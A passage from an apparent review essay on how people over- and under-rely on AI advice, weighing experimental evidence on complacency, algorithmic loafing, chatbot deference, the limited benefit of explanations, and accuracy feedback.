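- **Currency of skills.** The loss of skill that Bainbridge noticed affects knowledge of how a process works as well as manual ability, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

These difficulties can reinforce one another. A supervisor who cannot follow a calculation has few grounds for doubting its result, and so is more likely to assume that the machine is right.

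An operator's attitude towards automation is easy to confuse with how much attention she has to spare. In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported that complacency gets worse when people also have manual tasks, which draw their attention away from the automated one. The effect reverses when the automation is unreliable, and people then watch it more closely. Being busy therefore matters mainly when the operator believes she can safely leave the system alone.

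If an AI is right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a new user who checks its first 30 outputs has about a 55 percent chance of finding no errors (0.98 to the power of 30). With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 800. More than half the users of the better system would therefore find no errors in their first 30 checks, which would give them some reason to check less afterward.

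Checking less may be sensible, as Moray argued, if each error takes hours to find and does little harm. The danger is that the system's reliability can change. During the Allegheny County fault, the tool's earlier record was no longer a guide to the accuracy of the scores on the screen. A worker who had stopped opening the files because the scores had always seemed sound would have had no way to notice.

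In an experiment described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people who worked with a robot found about three of five defects, while those who worked alone found about four. The people paired with the robot believed they had taken responsibility for the task, but the researchers suggest that they looked at the information without consciously processing it. If so, neither a questionnaire nor a record of where someone looked would necessarily reveal the lapse. The experiment lasted only one session, and a long partnership with a machine could make people either more complacent or better at predicting its failures.

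More reliable automation can make a team perform worse. In a field experiment that Harvard's D3 Institute describes, recruiters did better with an AI that was about 75 percent accurate than with one about 85 percent accurate.

### Inducing loafing in the laboratory

Bhatt and Weller, who also co-wrote the 2022 review, worked with Isa Inuwa-Dutse and Alice Toniolo to see whether they could induce loafing. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in human-AI teams* reports their experiments, in which 239 people made criminal justice decisions with the help of an AI, across eight conditions. The researchers tried to induce loafing by exposing people to repeated correct decisions from the AI. They also tested explanations and validation by an external human approver, both of which they regarded as forms of transparency.

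The form of transparency typically did not affect how accurate people's decisions were, but differences appeared when the AI was wrong. People in the induced-loafing conditions did poorly, and their decision times varied. People who saw explanations alone were better at overriding the AI's incorrect decisions.

If a run of correct advice makes people less vigilant, their ability to catch errors can decline while overall accuracy stays level. As long as the AI is right, a person who has stopped checking gets the same results as a careful one.

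The evidence for using an external approver is weaker. Validation by another person did not typically improve accuracy, and the people who were better at catching errors were those who saw only explanations. An approver might even weaken a user's sense that the decision depends on her, as happens in social loafing, although this experiment doesn't establish that. The experiment spread 239 people over eight conditions, an average of about 30 in each, which is too few to detect modest differences reliably. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues also warn that an explanation can reinforce loafing by making the AI seem more competent, so the favourable result for explanations isn't conclusive.

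A larger doubt comes from *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment in which people reviewed an AI's suggestions. The accuracy of the early suggestions had no meaningful effect on performance. The strongest predictor was people's existing attitude to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more incorrect suggestions. This is also some evidence against the idea that a moderate attitude is best for vigilance, at least when the task is mainly to catch errors.

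People also made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the right value for each mistake they flagged. Some of what looks like trust in a machine may just be reluctance to do the extra work, which is closer to the original meaning of loafing.

### Deference to language models

In experiments, people often defer to chatbots. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research in which people answered questions and could consult a chatbot. They consulted it on more than half the trials, and when they did, they followed correct advice over 90 percent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 percent of the time.

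If we treat those figures as H = 0.9 and F = 0.8, sensitivity is about 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the checker in the hotel-review example. These users were only twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Under the break-even condition, their rejections would have helped only if the chatbot was right less than two thirds of the time.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how readily people abandon what they know, because those who opened the chat may have had no answer of their own. But the chatbot's wrong answers did make people less accurate. People who worked without it were right about 46 percent of the time. Those who had it available were right 71 percent of the time when it gave correct answers and about 31 percent when it gave wrong ones. Access to it also raised their confidence, even when its advice was wrong.

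In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants in five experiments could decline to answer questions. Those with access to AI advice almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned them nothing, they answered more questions than people without AI and felt more confident, but they were correct only about a third as often. They also gave fewer correct answers in total, so the AI advice must have replaced some correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

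When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no such effect, so incentives don't reliably keep people alert. The advice in these five experiments was mostly wrong, but people who have found chatbots useful elsewhere have some reason to expect good answers, and accepting them by default could serve those people well outside the laboratory.

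People do not always defer to AI, either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could change their answers after seeing advice from AI. When they started out right, the AI misled them only 1.7 percent of the time. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the advice, so underreliance was the more frequent error. Answering first may have anchored them to their own answers. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI.

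### Will aversion matter more in the long run?

According to the 2022 review, measures against aversion are likely to matter more as AI improves. If all errors are equally bad, the harm from blind acceptance falls towards zero as the AI becomes more accurate, while the harm from unjustified rejection rises slightly. Someone who accepts 1,000 outputs without checking accepts 200 errors if the AI is right 80 percent of the time, 20 if it is right 98 percent of the time and 1 if it is right 99.9 percent of the time. Someone who wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct outputs loses 80, 98 and almost 100 of them respectively.

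The chatbot results that PsyPost reports support this better than they might seem to. If people behaved the same way, access to the chatbot would raise their accuracy above the 46 percent they get working alone whenever it was right more than about 38 percent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 67 percent right, which is far better than working alone but well below the 90 percent they would get by always asking for its advice and accepting it. Although these users follow 80 percent of wrong advice, they would then lose more by not asking for good advice or not taking it than by following wrong advice.

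Field evidence supports this too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The argument is weaker where a few errors do most of the harm. The expected harm from accepting an output is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if wrong. If an AI's errors become ten times rarer and people respond by giving it decisions where an error is ten times as harmful, accepting its outputs blindly does as much expected harm per decision as before.

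People also seem to have trouble learning about such errors from experience. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In one of them, experienced participants favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For example, an adviser that beats the alternative by $1 in 95 rounds out of 100 and loses to it by $40 in the other five leaves its user $105 worse off overall. Someone who judges advisers by how often they win will still pick it. This suggests that people's trust in an AI could grow with its ordinary success rate, even when its rare failures do most of the harm.

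The 2019 work also treated "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same threshold, above which complacency stops being dangerous, but a system can be better than human and still make many errors. In one of the work's own examples, a system predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. If the system's errors were independent of the experts', at least one of the two would be right in 90 percent of cases, so a team that could tell which one to believe could gain a lot by paying attention.

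Widely used AI also changes how errors are distributed. If 1,000 offices handle the same kind of case, each with a 2 percent chance of error, and separate people make unrelated mistakes, about 20 offices get it wrong. Someone may then notice that the other 980 decided differently. If every office accepts the same model's output, usually none of them is wrong, but 2 percent of the time all 1,000 are wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but without disagreement between offices, people lose that chance to notice the mistake and correct it early.

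Asking a second AI may not restore that protection. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10 percent of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, compared with 1.7 percent overall. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. People evidently treat agreement as confirmation, which is reasonable if the advisers reached their answers independently but much less so if they learned from similar data and share blind spots. The experiment had only two AIs and no population of users, so it supports one step of the argument about shared errors but doesn't measure how much those errors harm society.

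Loss of skill complicates the comparison further, because the break-even condition depends on the user's ability as well as the AI's accuracy. A caseworker might stop reading files because the scores are usually right. After a few years she is worse at recognising a wrong score, so her rejections do more harm than before. Accepting every score may now be her best policy even if the tool hasn't improved. Anyone who examined her overrides at that point would conclude that she is averse to the tool, although her overrides got worse because she had deferred to it for years.

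Losing a skill does no harm if people will never need it again. It becomes a problem in the situation Bainbridge described, where people still have to handle the cases that the automation can't, and have had the least practice at them. The 2019 work draws on decades of research in aviation, shipping and process control for its account of the control problem. How quickly judgement fades in people who use AI for office decisions is a separate question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

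On balance, the review's claim is convincing for frequent decisions where errors are small, unrelated to one another and easy to reverse, such as sorting hotel reviews. It is much less convincing for child protection or bail, where one wrong output can do great harm and a software fault can affect many families at once. Aversion also appears to be declining without much help, so even if each rejection does a lot of harm, that alone doesn't make aversion the better target. A remedy that simply makes people accept more advice, as letting them modify an algorithm's forecasts may do, would have helped the participants who overrode good advice on a fifth of all trials, but it could easily have made things worse for the chatbot users who already followed four fifths of the wrong advice.

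## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Designers who add explanations to an AI usually hope that users will accept more of its right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones, raising H and lowering F. In many experiments, explanations have instead raised both, making users more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The exceptions are mostly tasks in which the explanation lets people check the answer itself or shows them what information the AI lacks.

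### Four ways to explain one output

Suppose an AI examines an advertisement for a used car and concludes that the price is too high. Its designers could explain that conclusion in four ways.

- A feature-based explanation shows which inputs counted. The car's age and mileage pushed the AI towards "overpriced", and its make pushed the other way.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three cars of the same model and year that sold for less.
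- A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the answer. If the car had done 30,000 fewer kilometres, the AI would have accepted the price.
- A written rationale from a language model is an argument in ordinary prose, such as "This would be a fair price for a well-kept car, but the photographs show rust around the wheels."

Each of these concerns a single output rather than the AI in general.

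All explanations simplify, and some mislead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's actual computation). A language model's rationale can read well and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A common way to find which inputs mattered is to delete or mask them one at a time and measure how much the output changes, which at least tests the model itself. If the AI marked the car down for its brand but wrote about rust, a buyer who inspects the wheels learns nothing about the AI's real reason, but she does learn something about the car, which may be enough to catch this particular mistake.

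### How an explanation could expose a mistake

Explanations are supposed to keep people vigilant by letting them spot a bad reason and reject the output based on it. Suppose the car's seller typed 300,000 kilometres instead of 30,000. The AI calls the car overpriced, and the explanation shows mileage as the main reason. The buyer checks the mileage against the photograph of the dashboard, notices the extra zero and ignores the advice. Without the explanation, she would have known only that the AI rated the car as overpriced.

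For an explanation to help the buyer catch a mistake, the mistake has to show in the explanation, and she has to read it, know enough to recognise the problem, and trust her own judgement over the AI's. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, she catches only 41 percent of the mistakes. Correct outputs also need to come with visibly better reasons than wrong ones, or she will reject good advice along with bad.

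An explanation can fail to help a car buyer catch the AI's mistakes for several reasons. If she can't judge the explanation, she may still take the fact that there is one as a sign that the AI is competent. She may get so much detail that she gives up, the overload that Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller warned about. Or she may reasonably decide that checking the explanation would take as long as pricing the car herself.

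### The pessimistic result

By 2020, many researchers had reported that explanations made human-AI teams more accurate. But in the studies reviewed by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone was more accurate than either the people or the team. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, the team was right 75 percent of the time and the AI alone 87 percent. An explanation could have improved the team's accuracy in such a study just by getting people to agree with the AI more often.

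Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain nothing by blindly agreeing with it. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Comparison groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence but no explanation.

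In every condition, the teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. People who saw explanations were often more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An earlier pilot with beer reviews suggests how this can happen. If the software highlights a cheerful opening sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

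The pilot also tested highlights for both possible answers, in different colours. These led to less overreliance than highlights for the AI's answer alone, presumably because they reminded people of the alternative. But they did not make the team more accurate. In the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed the case for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve accuracy either.

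### When checking is cheap enough

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a more hopeful reading of results like these. They argued that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Earlier experiments had mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to check. For example, reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage.

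A rough formula shows what is at stake. If we ignore the right outputs that a user might wrongly reject, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × v > c

where p is the AI's accuracy, d is the chance that a check exposes a mistake, v is the value of avoiding one, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a check exposes 70 percent of its mistakes, and a correct answer pays 50 cents. A check then earns 7 cents on average, so it is worth making only if the effort costs less than that. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, a check earns 0.7 cents. An explanation that people bother to read today may therefore go unread when the AI improves, unless it also becomes about ten times easier to check.

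Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them, as in earlier research. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. In the last study, the researchers adapted a method psychologists use to put a monetary value on mental effort. People placed a higher value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

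The studies show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. If the software draws a line from the entrance to the suggested exit, a user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A line that crosses no walls proves that the exit is correct, whether or not it reflects how the AI found it. No drawing could prove in this way that a car is worth $15,000. The effort account predicts that people will check more when checking is easy, but an easy check on a car's price might not reveal anything.

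### The average effect is very small

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,600 participants). Compared with people who had an AI without explanations, the advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person who had an AI with explanations would do better than one who had an AI without them about 53 times in 100.

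Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias using a standard checklist that covers problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate was 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

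The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The uncertainty intervals for the last two reach above 0.2 and below −0.1, so a modest benefit or harm from either type remains possible. Haag did not analyse written rationales separately, so the meta-analysis doesn't show whether rationales from language models work better.

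The measure is also a limitation, because all these effects concern overall accuracy. An explanation that raises H by some amount and F by another changes the accuracy of a team with two options by

p × (rise in H) − (1 − p) × (rise in F)

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they helped when the AI's advice was right and did harm when it was wrong, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A small positive average could come from greater vigilance or from greater agreement with an AI that is usually right. To tell these apart, we need separate results for right and wrong advice.

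### One explanation, two opposite effects

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an explanation can make the same person both more and less careful. In its experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a chart of how each feature of the car had affected the AI's estimate. The model was 98 percent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce recognisable mistakes, and chose cases so that it was right only half the time.

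The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and used a statistical model to link these bad switches to questionnaire responses. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Higher perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer bad switches (a coefficient of −0.255), which is what designers hope for. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these two attitudes were associated with more bad switches (0.211 and 0.217). The three values sum to 0.173, so on balance people who saw the AI as more transparent were more likely to switch from a right answer to its wrong one.

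The link to responsibility is more interesting because it resembles loafing in its original sense. A person who thinks the AI is responsible for the decision has less reason to make an effort, even if she fully understands the chart.

This account is tentative because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, which they measured after the task. People who had just followed the AI eight times might call it competent and clear to make sense of their behaviour. The simple correlation between having an explanation and making bad switches was only 0.105, which in a sample of 200 could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that the two pressures exist than that the harmful one outweighs the other. It did show that the AI's advice was bad for people in this setting, since they made an average of one bad switch each and only 0.6 good ones.

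*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides stronger evidence of harm. In the experiment, 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature charts, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details to see what the AI would do. Others got the same explanations through a scripted chat or from a GPT-4 agent that could answer any question they typed.

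When people were right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with the dashboard and 11 percent for those with the language-model agent. Final accuracy was 62 percent without explanations and between 63 and 67 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One version of the scripted chat asked people to compare the AI's reasons with the ones they had given for their own first answer. People in that group kept their right answers only 26 percent of the time, even though the comparison should have encouraged vigilance.

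Lack of effort can't be the only reason, because people with the language-model agent took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for those without explanations, though some of the extra time went on required steps. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. Even after a long, fluent conversation about the model, the agent's users were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the features that most influenced the AI.

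### More agreement with an AI that is usually right

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that accuracy can improve without people getting better at catching mistakes. 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them all advice and gave half of them a written explanation too. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers.

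The small rise in appropriate reliance described earlier came from people accepting more right advice. Across both comparisons, they accepted 74.6 percent of it with explanations and 69.9 percent without. Their acceptance of wrong advice rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so the formula above gives a rise in appropriate reliance of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points. If acceptance of wrong advice had also risen by 4.7 points, appropriate reliance would still have risen by more than 2 points. With an AI that was right half the time, those equal rises would have left appropriate reliance unchanged.

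Some people also saw two extra judgements from the AI, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. When the two judgements agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both judgements came from the same model and could share its errors, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the judgements agreed. When the judgements disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, even though the disagreement was the closest thing to a warning in the display.

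The explanations in this experiment described how the AI had reached its view but added no new evidence about the car. The researchers connect this to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's proposal that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. The maze studies also fit this proposal.

### Confidence without accuracy, and an exception

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. The students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

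Students' accuracy was 37.0 percent at the start, 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The explanation showed no benefit on trials where the AI was wrong, since accuracy on those trials was about 34 percent both before and after it. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it provides no evidence that the added confidence was justified.

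In a second experiment with similar puzzles, separate groups of 20 people received different kinds of help. People who saw a written rationale accepted 84 percent of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 16 percent of the time. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between those groups could have been due to chance.

The same researchers then got a very different result with LSAT questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5 percent of the time, while people who also saw its written rationales were right 72.5 percent of the time, more often than the AI itself. Unlike the explanations discussed so far, the rationales helped people both accept the AI's right answers, which rose from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and correct its mistakes, which rose from 27.5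 to 47.5 percent.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation suited the task. An LSAT question is a verbal argument, and a written rationale is also in words, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A reader given a written explanation of a grid of shapes has to turn it back into a picture first. The effort account also fits, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations most useful on harder tasks.

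This result seems to conflict with the LSAT task in the 2020 experiment, where explanations brought no significant gain. Cohen and colleagues gave another group the expert-written explanations from that experiment, and this group was right 55.5 percent of the time, much less often than the group that saw ChatGPT-5's rationales. Perhaps newer models write more useful arguments than the experts did. The comparison groups also differed, since those in the 2020 experiment saw the AI's confidence. Each group in the new experiment had only 20 people, all science and engineering students, who answered only ten questions. The 24-point gain will probably shrink when someone repeats the experiment with more people and more questions. Even with the rationales, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

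### Knowing what the algorithm leaves out

Most of the explanations so far describe why an AI gave a particular answer. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested the simpler approach of telling people what information the algorithm uses. This matters when a person has information the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose a shop manager has to predict sales of two coats, and an algorithm forecasts 100 for each. She has no special knowledge of the first coat, but her gut feeling is 140. She expects to sell 160 of the second because she knows that a local school has just added it to its uniform. If the shop then sells 100 of the first and 160 of the second, she would have been right to follow the algorithm for the first coat and her own estimate for the second.

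People tend instead to average the two forecasts, giving the algorithm the same weight every time, which the researchers call naive advice weighting. With a weight of 0.5, the manager predicts 120 and 130, and misses by 20 and 30. If she trusts the algorithm more and raises the weight to 0.75, she predicts 110 and 115. Her first forecast improves, but the second now misses by 45. No constant weight can get both right, because the correct weight is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Like the person who accepts a random half of the AI's labels, she trusts the algorithm moderately but doesn't adjust that trust to each case.

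In an online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They showed this bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and this cut the error by 25 percent. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and had them start from the algorithm's forecast, adjusting it only for their private information. This cut the error by 34 percent.

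The list of features works because it lets people work out what information the algorithm lacks. If the manager knows that the algorithm uses price, season and past sales, she can tell that its forecast doesn't reflect the school's decision. She can also tell that her general feeling about winter coats probably adds nothing, since the forecast already accounts for the season. Reading the list takes a few seconds, and she has to do it only once. Unlike a chart for each forecast, the list doesn't give her a new reason to be impressed by the algorithm every time.

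Such a list could have helped the caseworkers in Douglas County, who wrongly assumed that the tool used criminal records. A caseworker who believes that the score already includes a conviction may not consider it herself, and then it plays no part in the decision.

### Which explanations help, and where

Three of the experiments compared people who saw a language model's written explanations with people who saw only answers, either from the same model or from another AI. Each experiment has separate results for right and wrong advice.

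| Task | Used right advice (without → with explanations) | Avoided or corrected wrong advice (without → with explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Used-car prices (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Loan decisions, with a chat agent (He and colleagues) | 35% → 48% | 57% → 11% |

The levels in different rows aren't comparable, because the loan figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The fall from 40.0 to 37.7 percent and the rise from 35 to 48 percent could both be due to chance. Still, only the LSAT rationales came with better results on both sides.

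Explanations seem to help most when the user can see the material that the answer follows from, and the explanation makes the steps easier to follow. The tested examples are mazes and verbal logic. Explanations might also help with a calculation, a quotation from a contract or a short piece of code, if checking it takes less effort than producing it.

When the answer is an estimate based on many uncertain clues, as with car prices and loans, explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more. That is useful if the AI is clearly better than its users and harmful if it isn't, but either way it doesn't make people more vigilant. In the loafing experiment, however, people who saw explanations alone were better at overriding an AI's wrong advice on criminal justice decisions, which are also estimates. But the groups there were small too, and the larger loan experiment found the opposite.

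For estimates of this kind, there is better evidence for listing the features the algorithm uses than for explaining each output, as long as the user knows something the algorithm doesn't. A caseworker who has just spoken to a frightened neighbour, for example, knows something that the tool's records can't contain. She would probably gain more from one line about what the score leaves out than from a ranking of the factors behind it. However, the evidence comes from sales forecasting, where people find out much sooner than caseworkers do whether they were right.

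## Does it help to know how often the AI is right?

There are four ways to tell people how often an AI has been right. Suppose a volunteer names the animals in photographs from forest cameras, and an AI suggests a species for each one. Before she starts, the project's staff could tell her that the AI was right on 85 percent of a set of test photographs. They could keep a running total of the AI's correct suggestions on her screen, such as 212 out of 250. They could tell her after each photograph whether the AI was right. Or they could give her separate accuracy figures for different types of photograph, such as those taken by day and by night.

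A stated accuracy stays the same even if the AI gets worse, and a running total changes only slowly once it covers many cases. Feedback after each case also shows the volunteer which photographs the AI got wrong, but she has to look for a pattern herself. She doesn't have to do that if she sees accuracy figures for each type of case, as long as someone has picked types that matter.

These differences help explain why the 2022 review favours continuous feedback that compares the AI with its user. The comparison matters because someone who is right 70 percent of the time has good reason to defer to an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, but someone who is right 95 percent of the time does not. The feedback has to be current because a long record can hide a recent fault. Suppose the AI gets 850 of its first 1,000 photographs right and then, after someone installs new cameras, only 50 of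 the next 100. Its cumulative accuracy drops only from 85 to 82 percent, which is still higher than the volunteer's 70. But its recent accuracy is 50 percent, so she should rely on her own judgement.

### What one overall figure hides

Even an up-to-date total can mislead. Suppose the volunteer is equally good by day and at night, but the AI is not.

| Who decides | Day photographs (80% of the work) | Night photographs (20%) | Overall accuracy |
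|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Volunteer alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI by day, volunteer at night | 95% | 70% | 90% |

If she knows only that the AI is right 85 percent of the time, her best policy is to accept every suggestion, and the team stays at 85 percent. If the figure makes her wary and she uses her own answer for a random fifth of the photographs, the team falls to 82 percent. To reach 90 percent, she has to step in on the right fifth, which she can't identify from the overall figure.

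She accepts every daytime suggestion and ignores every nighttime one, so she accepts 89 percent of the AI's right answers and 27 percent of its wrong ones. She does about as well as the careful checker of hotel reviews, without examining any suggestions.

Her gain is the share of cases she takes over multiplied by her advantage on them, or 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 5 percentage points. If the AI were right on 75 percent of night photographs, it would still be much weaker at night than by day, but she would have no reason to take over because she is right on only 70 percent. So accuracy figures for each type of case help most when the AI is worse than its user on a type the user can recognise.

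### Claimed accuracy and observed accuracy

How much people care about an AI's claimed accuracy depends on whether they have seen it perform. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether one person on a speed date would want to see the other again. For each of 40 dates, participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their own. After the first 20, a screen showed how many they and the AI had each got right.

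In the first experiment, 1,994 people either received no figure for the AI's accuracy or read that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent. Everyone saw the same predictions, which were right for 80 percent of the first 20 dates. The figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on a separate set of test data but made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

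Before the halfway screen, people switched to the AI's prediction more often if they had read one of the two high accuracy figures. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched before the screen, and about 1.4 percent after it. A 10-cent bonus for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

The stated accuracy mattered even less when the AI did badly. In a second experiment with 757 people, the AI got either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 dates right. Among people who saw it score 55 percent, those who had read that it was 90 percent accurate no longer followed it detectably more than those who had read 60 percent. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the AI's score in the first half but gave everyone the same predictions in the second half. People followed the AI more if it had done well earlier, whether its stated accuracy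 was 50 or 90 percent.

In the first experiment, people who had read that an AI was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent agreed with it more often in the second half, as did every other group. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the AI's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the AI. The comparison had less effect when the AI scored far below its stated accuracy. People who had read "90 percent" and saw 55 did not clearly follow the AI more, even if their own score was lower still. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it supports the review's preference for showing people how the AI's accuracy compares with theirs. The researchers suggest that people make some predictions before they start using a model, so that they can see how accurate they are without it.

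These experiments show that people notice a track record, but rates of agreement and switching can't show whether people use it to catch mistakes.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, looked separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In their first experiment, 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, in one block without AI and three blocks with it. All three used the same AI, which was right about 93 percent of the time, but the researchers presented it as three different systems with an accuracy of 95 percent, 70 percent or unknown. Compared with the 95 percent label, the 70 percent label lowered people's odds of a correct answer by 17 percent when the AI was right and raised them by about 44 percent when it was wrong. Overall scores did not differ detectably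 between the three labels, though the average was highest when the AI's accuracy was given as unknown.

In signal detection terms, the label changed people's bias but barely changed their sensitivity. A truthful figure could still help people who reject too much good advice.

### Learning from one mistake at a time

The halfway screen in the speed-dating experiments gave people a summary of both scores. Watching mistakes as they happen can have the opposite effect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students in three studies used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason made them trust the aid and rely on it more,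 even when this was unwarranted.

One cause may be that people give failures more weight. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured trust after each interaction with automation and found that failures changed it more than successes did. If each failure lowered trust three times as much as each success raised it, trust would fall over time in any AI that is right less than 75 percent of the time, even if its user is right only half the time. A summary that includes the user's own score could correct for this, because people are unlikely to keep a fair count of their own mistakes.

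Feedback can also make people trust an AI too much. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people received feedback on their performance during a round in which the AI was always right. They then relied on the AI more, and made more errors once it started to give wrong answers.

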